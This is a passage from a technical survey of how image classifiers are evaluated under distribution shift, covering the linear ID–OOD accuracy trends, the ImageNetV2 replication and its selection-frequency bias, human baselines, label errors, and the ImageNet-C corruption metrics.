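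The linear fits were often very close. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, which repeats the original data collection, $R^2$ was 0.997 over 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst, it was 0.984. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Stopping a network's training at different points, or training it on anything from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, also only moved it along the line.

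Earlier theory had not predicted this. Under the classical results, a model's ID and OOD accuracies differ by at most some measure of the distance between the two distributions. Within that limit, two models with the same ID accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple case in which a line does appear. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the input be $y\mu$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, where $\mu$ is a vector. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers +1 if $\theta \cdot x$ is positive and −1 otherwise. Its ID accuracy is

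$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $a\mu + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ points in a random direction, and change $\sigma$ to $c\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{c\,\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

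With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier then falls close to the same line, with slope $a/c$. If $a = 0.7$ and $c = 1$, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy gets about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 80% gets about 72.2%.

The derivation also suggests when the linear trend will fail. An attacker chooses $\Delta$ using knowledge of $\theta$, so the last term no longer vanishes. Pretraining on other data can give a model information about $\Delta$, which may lift it above the line. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a shift that changes these relative strengths can break the trend. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and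 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

### Where the line fails

The worst failure that Miller and colleagues report is on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer in which the OOD images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A baseline fitted to these models would give values of $\rho$ of 20 points or more, positive or negative, that had nothing to do with a robustness technique.

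The correlation can even be negative, as Teney and colleagues (2022) reported. They gave a simple linear example in which adding spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without being a real sign of it, affects ID and OOD error differently. Similarly, whichever of Arjovsky's predictors $X_1$ and $X_2/15$ does better in the training environments does worse at $\beta = -200$.

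Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a combination of conditions that produces a negative trend. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images selected so that the region of the world was a spurious clue to the label, and added label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive without label noise, and also positive, though weaker, among networks trained on the noisy labels that did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early. Coloured handwritten digits showed the same pattern, and the correlation turned negative as the noise increased.

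Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using features irrelevant to the task. Those features do little harm on ID data, but a shift that changes them can flip many predictions. For linear classifiers that meet certain conditions, they prove a lower bound on the probability of such a flip, and the bound rises towards 1 as the classifier uses more irrelevant features. In their linear simulation, a larger dataset raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a fixed rate of label noise means more wrong labels to memorise. A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, however, and the positive trends on the usual ImageNet test sets suggest that ordinary amounts of label noise don't reverse them.

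In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) also question the line. They tested 3,000 designs of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight OOD datasets. A design's rank by ID accuracy was generally a poor guide to its rank by OOD accuracy, and the best designs of each size on ImageNet were generally not the best under shift.

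This conflicts less with Miller and colleagues' results than it seems to. The 3,000 networks were cut from three large trained networks, so they share weights, and within each group of 1,000 their ID accuracies span only about 1.4 points on average. Standard models in the 204-model testbed scatter around the ImageNetV2 line by nearly a point either way, so a line that predicts well between 60% and 85% ID accuracy may still predict poorly within so narrow a range. But the OOD accuracies in the 2025 study differed by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.85, and much of the difference was associated with one design choice, the width of the network's internal representation. Choosing among models with nearly equal ID accuracy therefore requires testing them on the shifted data.

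Testing requires labels, which are often missing for new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a partial substitute based on agreement, which is how often two neural networks give the same answer to the same image. Wherever OOD accuracy is linear in ID accuracy, OOD agreement is also linear in ID agreement. One can compute both agreement rates without OOD labels, which gives some evidence of whether a baseline will be useful.

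### Models with different training data

The models discussed so far had roughly the same training data, so it was clear which test set was in distribution. When models have different training data, the choice of ID set can determine which appear more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD set. With ImageNet as the ID set, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and so seemed more robust, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the ID set was a held-out part of YFCC.

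An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two models both score 70% on the shifted images. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC. The second was trained on YFCC and scores 60% on ImageNet and 80% on YFCC. Suppose that the earlier baseline, $\text{logit(OOD)} = \text{logit(ID)} - 0.6$, holds for either ID set. If ImageNet is the ID set, the first model has a $\rho$ of +1.3 points and the second has +24.8, because the baseline predicts only 45.2% OOD accuracy for a model that scores 60% on ImageNet. The two values swap if YFCC is the ID set, so each model looks more robust when the ID set is the one it was not trained on.

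Shi and colleagues instead predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x_1, x_2) = w_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + b$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the accuracies on the two ID sets. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained models on each dataset alone, on parts of each, and on mixtures of the two in different proportions, so that the pairs of ID accuracies covered a wide range. Captioned images have no class labels, so they matched the captions with the names of ImageNet classes to make a labelled test set.

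The second ID set made the largest difference for LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. Adding a second predictor can't lower $R^2$, but that alone would not explain increases this large. The LAION models' average $\rho$ across four OOD sets fell from +6.0 points to 0.0. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers, and that earlier studies found large gains because they used ImageNet as the only ID set.

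Results from models that were not used in the fit only partly support this. For LAION models trained and published by other researchers, the average $\rho$ fell from +22.6 points to +1.3, but on ImageNet-R it remained at +7.5. A $\rho$ of zero would mean that a model's scores on ordinary ImageNet and LAION images are enough to predict its accuracy on drawings and paintings. Training on LAION could still improve that accuracy, so the OOD accuracy itself is the relevant measure for a user who has to classify drawings.

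The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out models with private training data. It needs a test set for each training distribution, and it assumes that those test sets are much closer to one another than to the OOD set.

### How the baseline changes ρ

The value of $\rho$ depends on which baseline models are used to fit the line. When Shi and colleagues used ImageNet as the only ID set, they fitted one line to ImageNet models, LAION models and mixtures together. On ImageNet-R, the ImageNet models then had an average $\rho$ of −9.5 points and the LAION models +9.5. If they had fitted the line to standard ImageNet models alone, as Taori and colleagues do, the ImageNet models would have averaged about zero and the LAION models would probably have kept most of their 19-point lead. The models perform equally well in both cases, so values of $\rho$ from different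 papers can't be compared unless the baselines match.

The ID set need not be ImageNet, even when all the models were trained on it. For the consistency tests, Taori and colleagues used accuracy on single video frames as the ID accuracy. The figure of +6.7 points for adversarially trained models therefore measures robustness to small changes between frames, and excludes any accuracy the models lost in going from ImageNet photographs to video.

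The choice of scale matters most at ID accuracies where there are no standard models to fit the baseline to. Suppose all the standard models have ID accuracies between 80% and 90% and follow the invented line. For a model at 60%, extending the line on the logit scale gives a prediction of 45.2%. A straight line through the untransformed accuracies at 80% and 90% would give 39.8%, so the model's $\rho$ would be more than 5 points higher. Adversarially trained models often fall outside the range of the standard models. One ResNet-50 in the testbed scores 47.9% on ImageNet, well below the least accurate standard model, AlexNet, at 56.5%, so its $\rho$ of +1.35 on ImageNetV2 depends on extrapolating the baseline.

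Miller and colleagues also point out that, because the scale is nonlinear, anyone can raise $\rho$ without making a model better at anything. For example, if a ten-class model on the invented line has 90% ID and 83.2% OOD accuracy, replacing a random half of its answers with random guesses lowers these to 50% and 46.6%. The line predicts only 35.4% OOD accuracy for a model with 50% ID accuracy, so $\rho$ rises from zero to +11.1 points, while $\tau$ is −36.6.

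## Checking whether a drop comes from the model or the test set

Neither the OOD gap nor effective robustness shows why accuracy fell. The model may rely on something that changed between the two test sets. But the new images may also be harder for anyone to recognise, be mislabelled more often, or have been chosen because another model failed on them. ImageNetV2 is the most closely studied case. Its makers tried to match the original test set, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points.

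### Repeating ImageNet's collection

Recht and colleagues tried to replicate ImageNet's validation set. The validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while the training images come from several search engines. They searched Flickr for each class's WordNet synonyms and took pictures from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, because ImageNet might already have taken the good pictures from earlier years. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet, and so favour images that such models already recognise. The search produced 208,145 candidate images.

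Many candidate images did not show the intended object, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked them, as workers there had done for ImageNet. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and the name of one class, and ticked the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Every grid also contained a few of the original validation images, so the same workers judged old and new images together.

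Selection frequency varies a lot by class. Images of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while images of nails scored lower because workers confused the fastener with fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore matched selection frequency class by class. They sorted each class's validation images into five bands of selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. They then reviewed all 10,000 images by hand, replacing wrong images and near-duplicates, until nothing more needed changing after 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the images in the great white shark class showed physical models of sharks. The accuracy drop also appears in the version of the test set from before this review.

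They built two more versions from the same pool, with different rules for choosing images:

| Version | Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Ten in the same bands as the validation images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Ten with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

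The original validation images averaged 0.71. MatchedFrequency, the version people usually mean by "ImageNetV2", came closest. All three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers accepted, but the choice among them changes accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it.

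### Was it overfitting?

Because researchers often choose networks by their validation accuracy, an obvious suspicion was that the old scores were inflated. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the old and new test sets, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ the distributions behind them, and $A$ a model's accuracy. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts (they write it with errors, which only changes the signs):

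$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}} - A_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity term is the inflation from reusing the old test set. The distribution term is the real difference between the two kinds of data. The sampling term is chance variation. With 10,000 images, it is at most about 1 point in either direction at 95% confidence, or 2 points at 99.99%.

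One model's results can't show whether its drop comes from tuning on the validation set or from a difference between the old and new images, but comparing many models can help. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images. They lost slightly less. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 12.5 points, and the best model of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop of 10.7 points. The order of the models also hardly changed.

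Recht and colleagues also ran a cross-validation test. They replaced 50,000 training images with the validation images, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, and tested it on the images they had removed. They did this five times, removing different images each time. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses, was about 92.6% each time, compared with 92.5% on the usual validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The removed images were therefore no harder than the validation images, even though nobody had used them to compare published models.

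This is good but not conclusive evidence against overfitting. Reuse of the test set could have inflated every model's score by a similar amount without changing the trend across models. Researchers also tune networks to reach high training accuracy, so the training images may not be entirely untouched either. Recht and colleagues say that a clean test would need unreleased images from the original collection. They conclude that the distribution term dominates, because the new images are slightly harder.

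### Noise in the selection frequencies

That conclusion is puzzling because Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on the best available measure of difficulty. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would accept an image. Some images score high by luck, and a pool of mostly poor images contains more of them.

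Suppose every image is either clear, in which case each worker accepts it 90% of the time, or ambiguous, in which case each worker accepts it 60% of the time. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, 800 are clear and 200 are ambiguous, while of 1,000 Flickr candidates, 200 are clear and 800 are ambiguous. Suppose we keep only the images that exactly nine of ten workers accepted. A clear image has a 38.7% chance of being kept, and an ambiguous one has a 4.0% chance.

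| Source | Clear images with 9 of 10 | Ambiguous images with 9 of 10 | Ambiguous share | Average true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 310 | 8 | 2.5% | 89% |
| Flickr | 77 | 32 | 29% | 81% |

Although both groups have an observed selection frequency of 0.9, a classifier that gets 80% of clear images and 50% of ambiguous ones right will score about 79% on the ImageNet group and 71% on the Flickr group. This 8-point drop appears even though the classifier is equally accurate on clear images from both sources, and on ambiguous images from both sources. Having more workers judge each image would fix this. Among Flickr images that 36 of 40 workers accepted, only about one in 2,000 would be ambiguous.

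Engstrom and colleagues derive a general version for a simple model. Let the true selection frequencies $s$ follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution for Flickr candidates and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet. If $n$ workers judge each image, matching on their votes gives a new test set whose true frequencies follow

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

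This is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered one. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, unfiltered Flickr makes up 29% of the mixture when there are ten workers and 9% when there are 40.

The bias can't be detected in the votes that produced it, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original votes, ImageNetV2 had been 2 points ahead. The new workers accepted more images overall, probably because they were better paid and all had good records. But they did not know which set an image came from, so this is unlikely to have favoured either set.

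The original votes show the same problem. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they used five workers' votes to choose images and the remaining votes to check them, the first five votes overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

### The corrected drop

To estimate the drop without this bias, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's:

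$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \int_0^1 a(s)\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\,ds$$

Here $a(s)$ is the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true frequency $s$. Nobody can observe $s$ directly, so they tried three approaches. Treating the 40-worker frequencies as exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time, brought it to 4.6. Their preferred method fits smooth curves for the true frequencies and for $a(s)$, then calculates which votes those curves would produce. It gives a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

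The 3.6-point figure depends on several assumptions. The curves must have roughly the right shape, but the result changed little when Engstrom and colleagues varied the curves' flexibility. The method also treats every worker as equally likely to accept a given image, although some accept more images overall. Engstrom and colleagues think that allowing for this would probably explain more of the drop. Finally, the ImageNet images have passed both the original workers' standards and the new ones, while the ImageNetV2 images have passed only the new. This could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but the effect is hard to measure without more detail on how ImageNet was collected.

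The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting as an explanation. Before it, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.13 extra points on ImageNetV2. After it, the figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, so later models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the original ones. They still show no clear sign of the larger drops that overfitting would predict.

The other 8.1 points are calculated correctly, and the models do get those images wrong. But these errors are now explained as failures on images that fewer people accept, rather than on new images of the same difficulty.

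The size of a drop depends on the reference set. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested networks on CO3D, a set of everyday objects that people filmed while walking around them. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 and 15.6 points lower than on ImageNet. Abbas and Deny preferred ImageNetV2 as the reference because nobody had tuned the networks on it. But if its images are also less clear than ImageNet's, using its lower score as the reference hides part of the loss. The comparison also covers only ten classes, and the usual ImageNetV2 has ten images of each, so the reference set would have only 100 images.

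### Testing people on both sets

Another check is to measure human accuracy on both test sets. If people also do worse on the new images, the images are probably harder or the labels worse. If people do equally well on both sets but the model does not, the new images are recognisable and their labels are mostly right, so the drop comes from the model. Recht and colleagues tried this on a small scale with CIFAR-10 and found that the new images hardest for the models did not significantly lower average human accuracy.

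Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, made this check for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They first had to decide what counts as a correct answer. An image labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a coffee mug, and an African elephant with tusks also belongs to the ImageNet class "tusker". Three of the researchers reviewed every answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 images and marked it right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label.

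Five people then practised on ImageNet validation images, but not on ImageNetV2. For the test, they labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. They could consult a guide to similar classes and 100 training images per class. ResNet-50's accuracy was 84.2% on ImageNet and 75.7% on ImageNetV2. The best model, trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The five people's changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.5.

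With 1,000 images in each set, the sampling error on one person's change is about ±2 points, so a small human drop remains possible, but one as large as the models' is very unlikely. All five participants also co-wrote the study, and three had reviewed the images beforehand, then stayed away from the data for six months. The two who had never seen the images lost 0.9 and 0.7 points, which suggests memory did not produce the result.

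The human result may be consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that workers accept ImageNetV2 images less often. Selection frequency records quick judgements by people with no special training, whereas Shankar and colleagues gave trained people as long as they liked, and some images took them 40 minutes. ImageNetV2 could contain more images that need a careful look, a difficulty that trained people overcome and the networks don't.

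A human baseline also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. There were only ten images that all five people got wrong, and nine of them showed dogs. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, and the best model does well on them. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best human scores were 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, compared with 95.0% and 89.1% for the best model. If the new test set had contained many more dogs than the old one, human accuracy would probably have dropped for reasons unrelated to image quality.

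### Label errors

Wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of every good model, so a shifted set with more of them produces a gap even if the model is no less able on it. Suppose a classifier names the object correctly in 80% of images in both sets, and that 2% of the ID labels and 10% of the OOD labels are wrong. If its answer never matches a wrong label, it scores 78.4% on the ID set and 72.0% on the OOD set, a gap of 6.4 points.

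As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and 5% of the test labels are wrong, it will appear to make errors on 14.5% of the images. In nearly a third of those cases, the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

The size of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet depends partly on whether classifiers see the whole scene or only the labelled object. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and reported that accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points compared with ImageNet. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) objected that the classifiers had been run on whole scenes. If a photograph of a hammer on a kitchen table is labelled only "hammer", a classifier that correctly names something else on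 the table is marked wrong. Borji cropped the images to the labelled object and recovered about 10 to 15% relative to the published results, but still concluded that the models did very badly.

But cropping also removes clutter and makes the object larger, which changes part of what ObjectNet was meant to vary. To measure the gap fairly, one would have to crop the ImageNet images too. Shankar and colleagues instead accepted any correct label, which deals with the ambiguity without changing the images. On ImageNetV2, the models' drops were 5 to 8 points with this scoring, compared with 11 or more with single-label scoring.

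The ID labels also need checking. *Are we done with ImageNet?* relabels the ImageNet validation set more carefully and finds that recent models' gains are substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from learning patterns in the original labels, such as which object is labelled when an image contains several, and these patterns may not hold in a test set labelled by other people.

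### Selection by failure

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores close to zero on it by design. The network's large gap is therefore not evidence that it is less robust than other networks.

Suppose two networks each get 75% of a pool of candidate test examples right, and the second gets 30% of the first one's errors right. On a test set made only of the first network's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 30%. If the test set's makers had selected the second network's errors instead, the second would have scored 0%.

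The same selection explains why the accuracy plot for ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Suppose each image has a fixed difficulty and a network correctly classifies every image below its skill level. ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of ImageNet images right, so if the candidates are as difficult as ImageNet's images, filtering leaves only the hardest 23.9%. Any weaker network scores zero on them. A network with 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet gets 4.0 of those 23.9 percentage points right, or 16.7% of the filtered set. Beyond the bend, each extra point on ImageNet adds about 4.2 points on the filtered set.

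Taori and colleagues found that the real line is steeper than the simple model predicts: above the bend, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The model explains the bend but not all of the slope, which also depends on the photographs collected for ImageNet-A. A new network that gains 2 points on ImageNet and 16 on ImageNet-A has therefore only followed the trend, though the 16 points would look like a breakthrough in robustness if they were reported without it.

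Choosing images because a model recognises them can also distort a gap. For their test set, ObjectPose, Abbas and Deny rendered 17 objects at unusual angles, choosing objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. This rule is reasonable because it shows that the objects look realistic enough for a network to recognise, but it also guarantees ResNet-50 a high reference score, so its gap may be somewhat too large compared with those of the other 37 networks.

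### Before blaming the model

The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Find out whether any model helped to choose the images, through filtering or a search engine's ranking. If one did, leave it out of the comparison and treat close relatives with caution. Retraining the filter network with a new random seed shows how much of its failure is due to selection, because any accuracy the new copy gains can't come from a better design.
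2. Test the model on fresh images from the training source. If accuracy falls there as well, the old test score was probably inflated.
3. Draw a random sample of the model's errors on both sets and have people judge the answers without seeing which set each image came from. A sample of 200 errors per set gives the share of bad labels to within about 7 points.
4. Mix images from both sets and have the same annotators rate them. Use new votes, never the ones that decided which images to include, and compare accuracy among images with similar ratings.
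5. Test trained people on both sets, with the same labels and scoring rule as the model, and report the result by type of class.

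## Measuring corruption robustness with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C avoids many of the problems that make the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 hard to explain. It consists of artificially corrupted copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so both test sets have the same photographs, classes and labels. If a model does worse on the copies, the corruption is the cause, although a very strong corruption may have hidden the object from people too.

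### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 common kinds of image damage, in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom (as when a camera moves quickly towards the object) |
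| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens or window, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic (stretching or shrinking small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to severe. Where possible, the programs also add random variation. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four more corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for use while developing a method. Some papers average over all 19, so their scores differ from the standard ones.

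Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the 15 test corruptions, and anyone who does should say so. Other distortions are allowed, as are ordinary cropping and mirroring. The rule lets the benchmark measure how a model copes with corruptions it has not seen before. People cope easily with unfamiliar distortions, such as a new Instagram filter.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

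Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For one corruption, let $e_s$ be the model's error rate at severity $s$ and $r_s$ the error rate of AlexNet, the reference network. The corruption error is

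$$\text{CE} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5}{r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4 + r_5}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. Lower scores are better for both measures, and papers usually print them as percentages without the percent sign, so AlexNet scores 100.

A model can have a low CE just because it makes few errors on clean images. Relative CE therefore compares the increases over the clean error rates, which are $e_0$ for the model and $r_0$ for AlexNet:

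$$\text{Relative CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (e_s - e_0)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (r_s - r_0)}$$

This is the model's average OOD gap on the corruption, divided by AlexNet's. Relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model has a clean error of 24%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and the following invented errors on one corruption:

| Severity | Model error | AlexNet error | Model gap | AlexNet gap |
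|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 16 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 52 | 70 | 28 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 80 | 40 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 78 | 90 | 54 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 95 | 66 | 51.5 |
| Sum | 324 | 395 | 204 | 177.5 |

The CE is 324/395, or 82.0%, and the relative CE is 204/177.5, or 114.9%. The model makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but the corruption reduces its accuracy more than it reduces AlexNet's.

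The clean error has to be subtracted at every severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula without brackets after the summation sign, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error only once. In the example, this would give 300/351.5, or 85.3%, and the model would look better than AlexNet on both measures. The results they report for ResNet-50 on glass blur, a CE of 89 and a relative CE of 126, show that the clean error is subtracted five times. Working back from the rounded CE gives a relative CE of about 127 with five subtractions and 93 with one.

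Like any raw gap, relative mCE can make a bad model look good. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes gets a perfect relative mCE of zero, although its mCE is about 129. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is a less extreme example. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 94.0 for it, which is worse than the standard version's 76.7. But its relative mCE, calculated from their figures, is about 76, which is better than the standard version's 105.0.

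### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of networks from the preceding years:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Clean error nearly halved from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE did not improve. AlexNet's average error over all the corruptions is 78.9% and ResNet-50's is about 61.0%, so their OOD gaps are about 35 and 37 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the lower mCEs mostly reflect better accuracy in general.

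This conclusion does not hold for every network tested. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 that processes the image along many parallel paths, has a clean error of 22.9%, only one percentage point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. A larger version, ResNeXt-101, has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, with an error of 25.6%, but has a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). Some design changes therefore reduced the damage from corruption by more than their effect on clean accuracy would suggest.

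### What the average hides

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is an average that includes a CE of 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur. Its average error is about 32% on brightness, 8 points above its clean error, and about 74% on glass blur, 50 points above. AlexNet's gap on glass blur is smaller, at 39 points. The mCE is therefore of little use for choosing a network for a camera behind textured glass.

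A method can also improve performance on some corruptions and worsen it on others. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a CE of 72 on pixelation, better than the standard network's 77, but its CE on fog is 118, compared with 66. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found the same pattern on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Adversarial training improved average accuracy across the corruptions, but accuracy at the most severe contrast setting fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

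Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions unequally. Cutting a model's error by one percentage point lowers its CE by 1.8 on brightness and by 1.1 on impulse noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 as its reference, points out that the choice of baseline cannot change the order of models on any single corruption. But it can change their order on the average. Suppose model P's error is 10 points lower than model Q's on brightness and 15 points higher on impulse noise. Q has the lower average error on the two corruptions, but P has the lower average CE, because P's CE is 17.7 lower than Q's on brightness and only 16.3 higher on impulse noise.

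The weights are more uneven in relative mCE. AlexNet's gap is 48.8 points on impulse noise but 17.2 on JPEG compression, so the same loss of accuracy counts almost three times as much on JPEG compression. SqueezeNet's relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression accounts for nearly half of the amount by which its relative mCE exceeds 100.

For these reasons, the 15 CEs and the plain error rates are worth reporting alongside the mean. For example, in *From Code to Field* (2025), which tests networks that diagnose disease in mango leaves, Xception had a lower mCE than the two ResNets tested, but its relative CE was above 130 on several kinds of noise.

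### Training on similar distortions

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, is one of the most effective ways to lower mCE. The rule against training on the 15 test corruptions still allows many other alterations, such as speckle noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with speckle noise, mCE fell from 76.7 to 68.3. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the three noise corruptions, whose CEs fell from 80, 82 and 83 to 51, 47 and 55. The CEs for zoom blur and fog did not change.

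An augmentation can also resemble a corruption in less obvious ways. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several simple augmentations and tested them on motion blur. None of the augmentations was a blur, but the geometric ones helped a lot, while the colour ones did not help. The training procedure overlaid altered copies of an image, and shifted copies overlaid in this way look much like motion blur.

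To measure such resemblances, they describe each transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$. They then draw a large sample $A$ of augmentations from a training scheme and find the one closest to the average version of a corruption $c$:

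$$d = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

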